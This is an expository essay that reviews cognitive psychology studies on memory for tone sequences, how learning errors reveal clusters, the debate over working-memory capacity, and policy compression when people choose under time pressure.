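*A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to sequences of two tones, A and B. It proposes that people describe such sequences in a mental language with two instructions, "same again" and "switch". A description can repeat an instruction or a group of instructions any number of times. Because the language can't express every possible program, a computer can find the shortest description of a sequence, whereas Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general. The description lengths that the paper reports work out at 2 for each instruction plus 1 for each digit in the number of repetitions.

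Two of their sequences contained eight of each tone:

AABBAABBAABBAABB

AABBABABAABBABAB

The first sequence can be described as "play the tone twice, then switch, and do this eight times". This description uses two instructions and two one-digit numbers, which gives it a length of 6. The second sequence has a longer description because it needs one rule for AABB, another for ABAB, and a number for how many times to repeat the whole. The most irregular sequence in the experiment needed ten instructions and had a description length of 23.

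Participants heard one sequence over and over and had to respond when a tone was wrong. Across ten sequences of 16 tones, a sequence's complexity had a correlation of 0.98 with a score combining speed and errors. Each extra unit of complexity worsened the score by about 51 milliseconds, and at the highest complexity people noticed only 41 per cent of the wrong tones. They did about equally well on all four sequences with a complexity of 6, which ranged from simple alternation to eight As followed by eight Bs.

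Complexity mattered less in shorter sequences. After allowing for how often one tone normally followed another, each unit of complexity added about 52 milliseconds to the score with 16 tones, 24 with 12, 11 with eight and 1 with six, the last of which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People can probably remember six tones as they are and need to compress only longer sequences. A long but regular sequence can therefore be as easy as a short irregular one. The average score was 766 milliseconds for AAAAAABBBBBB (complexity 6) and 778 for ABAAAB (complexity 10).

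People don't always seem to find the shortest description. ABBAAB can be split into AB, BA and AB, each the reverse of the one before, which gives a description of length 5. But this splits the pairs BB and AA, which listeners tend to hear as units. A revised measure requires the description to keep such runs whole, which raises its length to 9. ABBAAB played twice was harder than the original measure predicted, and the revised measure fitted the data better overall.

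Planton and colleagues chose the longer sequences with their own language in mind, and they acknowledge that a different selection might favour another measure. One alternative measure, which averages the amount of change over all parts of a sequence, did almost as well in a simple comparison across lengths, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.82 for theirs. But their measures also came out ahead on the sequences of six and eight tones, where they had tested all the suitable sequences rather than a selection.

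### How errors of memory can reveal larger patterns

The tone sequences repeated exactly, but in many real sequences some events are only more likely than others. Lynn, Kahn and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory*, studied what people learn about such sequences. Participants saw a row of five squares, with one or two in red and the rest in grey, and pressed the keys that matched the red squares. There were 15 pictures, and each participant responded to sequences of 1,500 pictures. Only four pictures could follow any given picture, each with a 25 per cent probability.

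In one version, the pictures formed three clusters of five, and most transitions stayed within a cluster. People responded 35 milliseconds faster when the next picture was in the same cluster than when it was in another. Someone who had counted the transitions perfectly would expect all four possible successors equally, and should respond to them equally fast. In a second version, the links between pictures formed a regular grid without clusters, and responses were 23 milliseconds slower on average than in the first. The effect of clusters remained when the researchers controlled for how recently each picture had appeared.

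Lynn and colleagues explain these results by assuming that people sometimes misremember the order of events. To learn a transition, a learner has to recall which picture came before the current one, but may instead recall a picture from Δt steps earlier. The model assumes that the brain minimizes

β × (average Δt) − (entropy of the recalled position),

where β is the importance of accuracy. Precise recall has low entropy, so the second part makes precision costly. The recall probabilities that minimize the total are

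P(Δt) = (1 − e^(−β)) × e^(−βΔt).

With β = 0.3, the learner recalls the right picture about 26 per cent of the time, the one before it 19 per cent and the one before that 14 per cent. If A is the table of true transition probabilities, the learner's expectations after a long sequence are

(1 − e^(−β)) × (A + e^(−β)A² + e^(−2β)A³ + …),

where A² gives the probabilities of getting from one picture to another in two steps, A³ in three, and so on.

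These mistakes help the learner pick up the clusters because a sequence usually stays in one cluster for several steps. A picture recalled from too early tends to come from the same cluster as the right one, so the learner strengthens a link within that cluster. A learner who makes very few errors knows the individual transitions but doesn't favour those within clusters, while one who makes very many can't tell which pictures follow which. At error rates in between, the model's simulated learner can expect transitions within a cluster more than 1.6 times as strongly as transitions between clusters.

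The model also predicted how people would react to transitions that broke the rules. In another experiment, 78 people saw sequences with 50 forbidden transitions mixed in. They were 28 milliseconds slower when the new picture was normally three or four steps away than when it was two steps away. Someone who only counted transitions would have found them all equally surprising, because none had occurred before.

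In the main experiment, β varied greatly. Of 358 sequences of responses, 40 fitted a learner who made no memory errors, and 73 fitted one who had learned nothing about the transitions. For the rest, β averaged 0.30. A separate memory test, in which people judged whether a letter matched one from a few letters earlier, gave a value of 0.32. The close averages support the model, but individuals' values on the two tasks correlated at only 0.28. Lynn and colleagues also note that a learner who planned several steps ahead would form much the same kind of expectations, so the reaction times alone can't show that memory errors are the cause.

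### About four items, or a shared resource

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind and use at one time. In the 1950s George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* reports Nelson Cowan's later estimate of four items, give or take one, when people rely as little as possible on long-term memory or grouping. Balog and Bakken limited their simulated schoolchildren to four notes for this reason. An item can be a familiar group, or chunk. The digits 1066 are four items to someone who has never seen them together, but one item to someone who knows the date of the Battle of Hastings.

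Psychologists disagree about whether there is a limit on the number of items working memory can hold. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025) describes the two main positions. According to the "slots" theory, people store a few items precisely and have to guess the others. According to the "resource" theory, they can store any number of items, but each extra item makes every memory less precise. A person who sees eight coloured squares would remember about four colours well on the first theory, and all eight vaguely on the second. Very vague memories can look like guesses, which makes the theories hard to tell apart.

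If working memory has only a few slots, the precision of stored items should stop falling once the slots are full. *No fixed item limit in visuospatial working memory* (Schneegans and Bays, 2016) tested this by asking people to point to the remembered positions of objects. Their responses became more variable as the number of objects rose from one to eight, with no levelling off. *Failure of self-consistency in the discrete resource model of visual working memory* (Bays, 2018) used published data to estimate the number of slots from how often people guessed, and again from how much their answers varied, and found that the two estimates disagreed.

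The result also depends on how people are tested. In some experiments, a cue appears after the objects have vanished and shows which one will be tested. *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice* (2021) explains that with such cues the estimated capacity rises with the number of objects shown, so ordinary tests miss weaker memories that people can still use. Cowan's figure of four usefully summarizes how people do on a certain kind of test, but these results make it doubtful that the mind has four separate places for items.

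### Choosing in a hurry

Time can restrict behaviour even when people have little to remember. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) showed participants one of three images on each trial and had them press one of three keys, some of which were more likely to earn a reward. They measured how much information the choices carried about the images using mutual information, which is the average number of bits that knowing the image saves in describing the choice. If the images are equally common and each has its own key, perfect responses carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Someone who always presses the same key conveys zero bits.

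In the test of time pressure, 200 participants had two seconds to respond in one condition and one second in the other. Two of the three images had the same best key, so perfect responses carried about 0.92 bits of information about the image. With less time, participants' choices carried less information about the image, and participants earned less reward. The average drop in information was half the standard deviation of the change across participants.

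People in a hurry were also more likely to respond to the third image by pressing the key that was right for the other two. Their errors on those two images showed no matching increase, as they might have if people had been pressing keys at random. Lai and Gershman's model predicts this pattern, because using one key for everything takes less information than choosing a key for each image.

In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025), participants saw six images, each with its own right key. The right key earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 0.18, and a seventh, safe key always earned 0.2. To earn the most points on average, a person should press the safe key unless they are at least 32 per cent sure of the right one. The researchers analysed data from 75 participants, who had 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds to respond. With shorter deadlines, participants'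 choices carried less information about the image, and they used fewer different keys and pressed the safe one more often. They had been shown the right keys and given practice beforehand, so their choices probably carried less information more because they struggled to use what they knew in time than because they had failed to learn it.

Not everyone adapted well. Thirteen of the 75 people earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe key. The researchers had excluded another 26 for missing too many deadlines, so the results describe only people who could meet enough of them.

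### Practice, notation and tools

These experiments give a fairly good idea of which patterns are hard for people who work in their heads with familiar concepts. They can't establish a fixed limit on what people can learn, because the difficulty of a pattern can change. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes an experiment by Brady and colleagues in which people had to remember displays of eight colours arranged in pairs. Some pairs appeared more often than others, and people remembered the colours in the more frequent pairs better. The estimated number of colours they could remember rose during the experiment, although every display contained eight.

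A new notation can have a larger effect. There are 16 possible groups of four tones. Someone who had learned a name for each group could remember any sequence of 16 tones as four names, which is within Cowan's estimate. The most irregular sequence in Planton and colleagues' experiment would need no more names than the most regular one. Learning the names would take practice, but only once. Similarly, someone who knows the rule "an even number of these three properties" can sort a type VI category without memorizing its members.

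A listener with pencil and paper could write the sequence down and check each repetition against the page, so the length of the sequence's description would hardly matter. But the page would be little help if the listener had only half a second to press a key.
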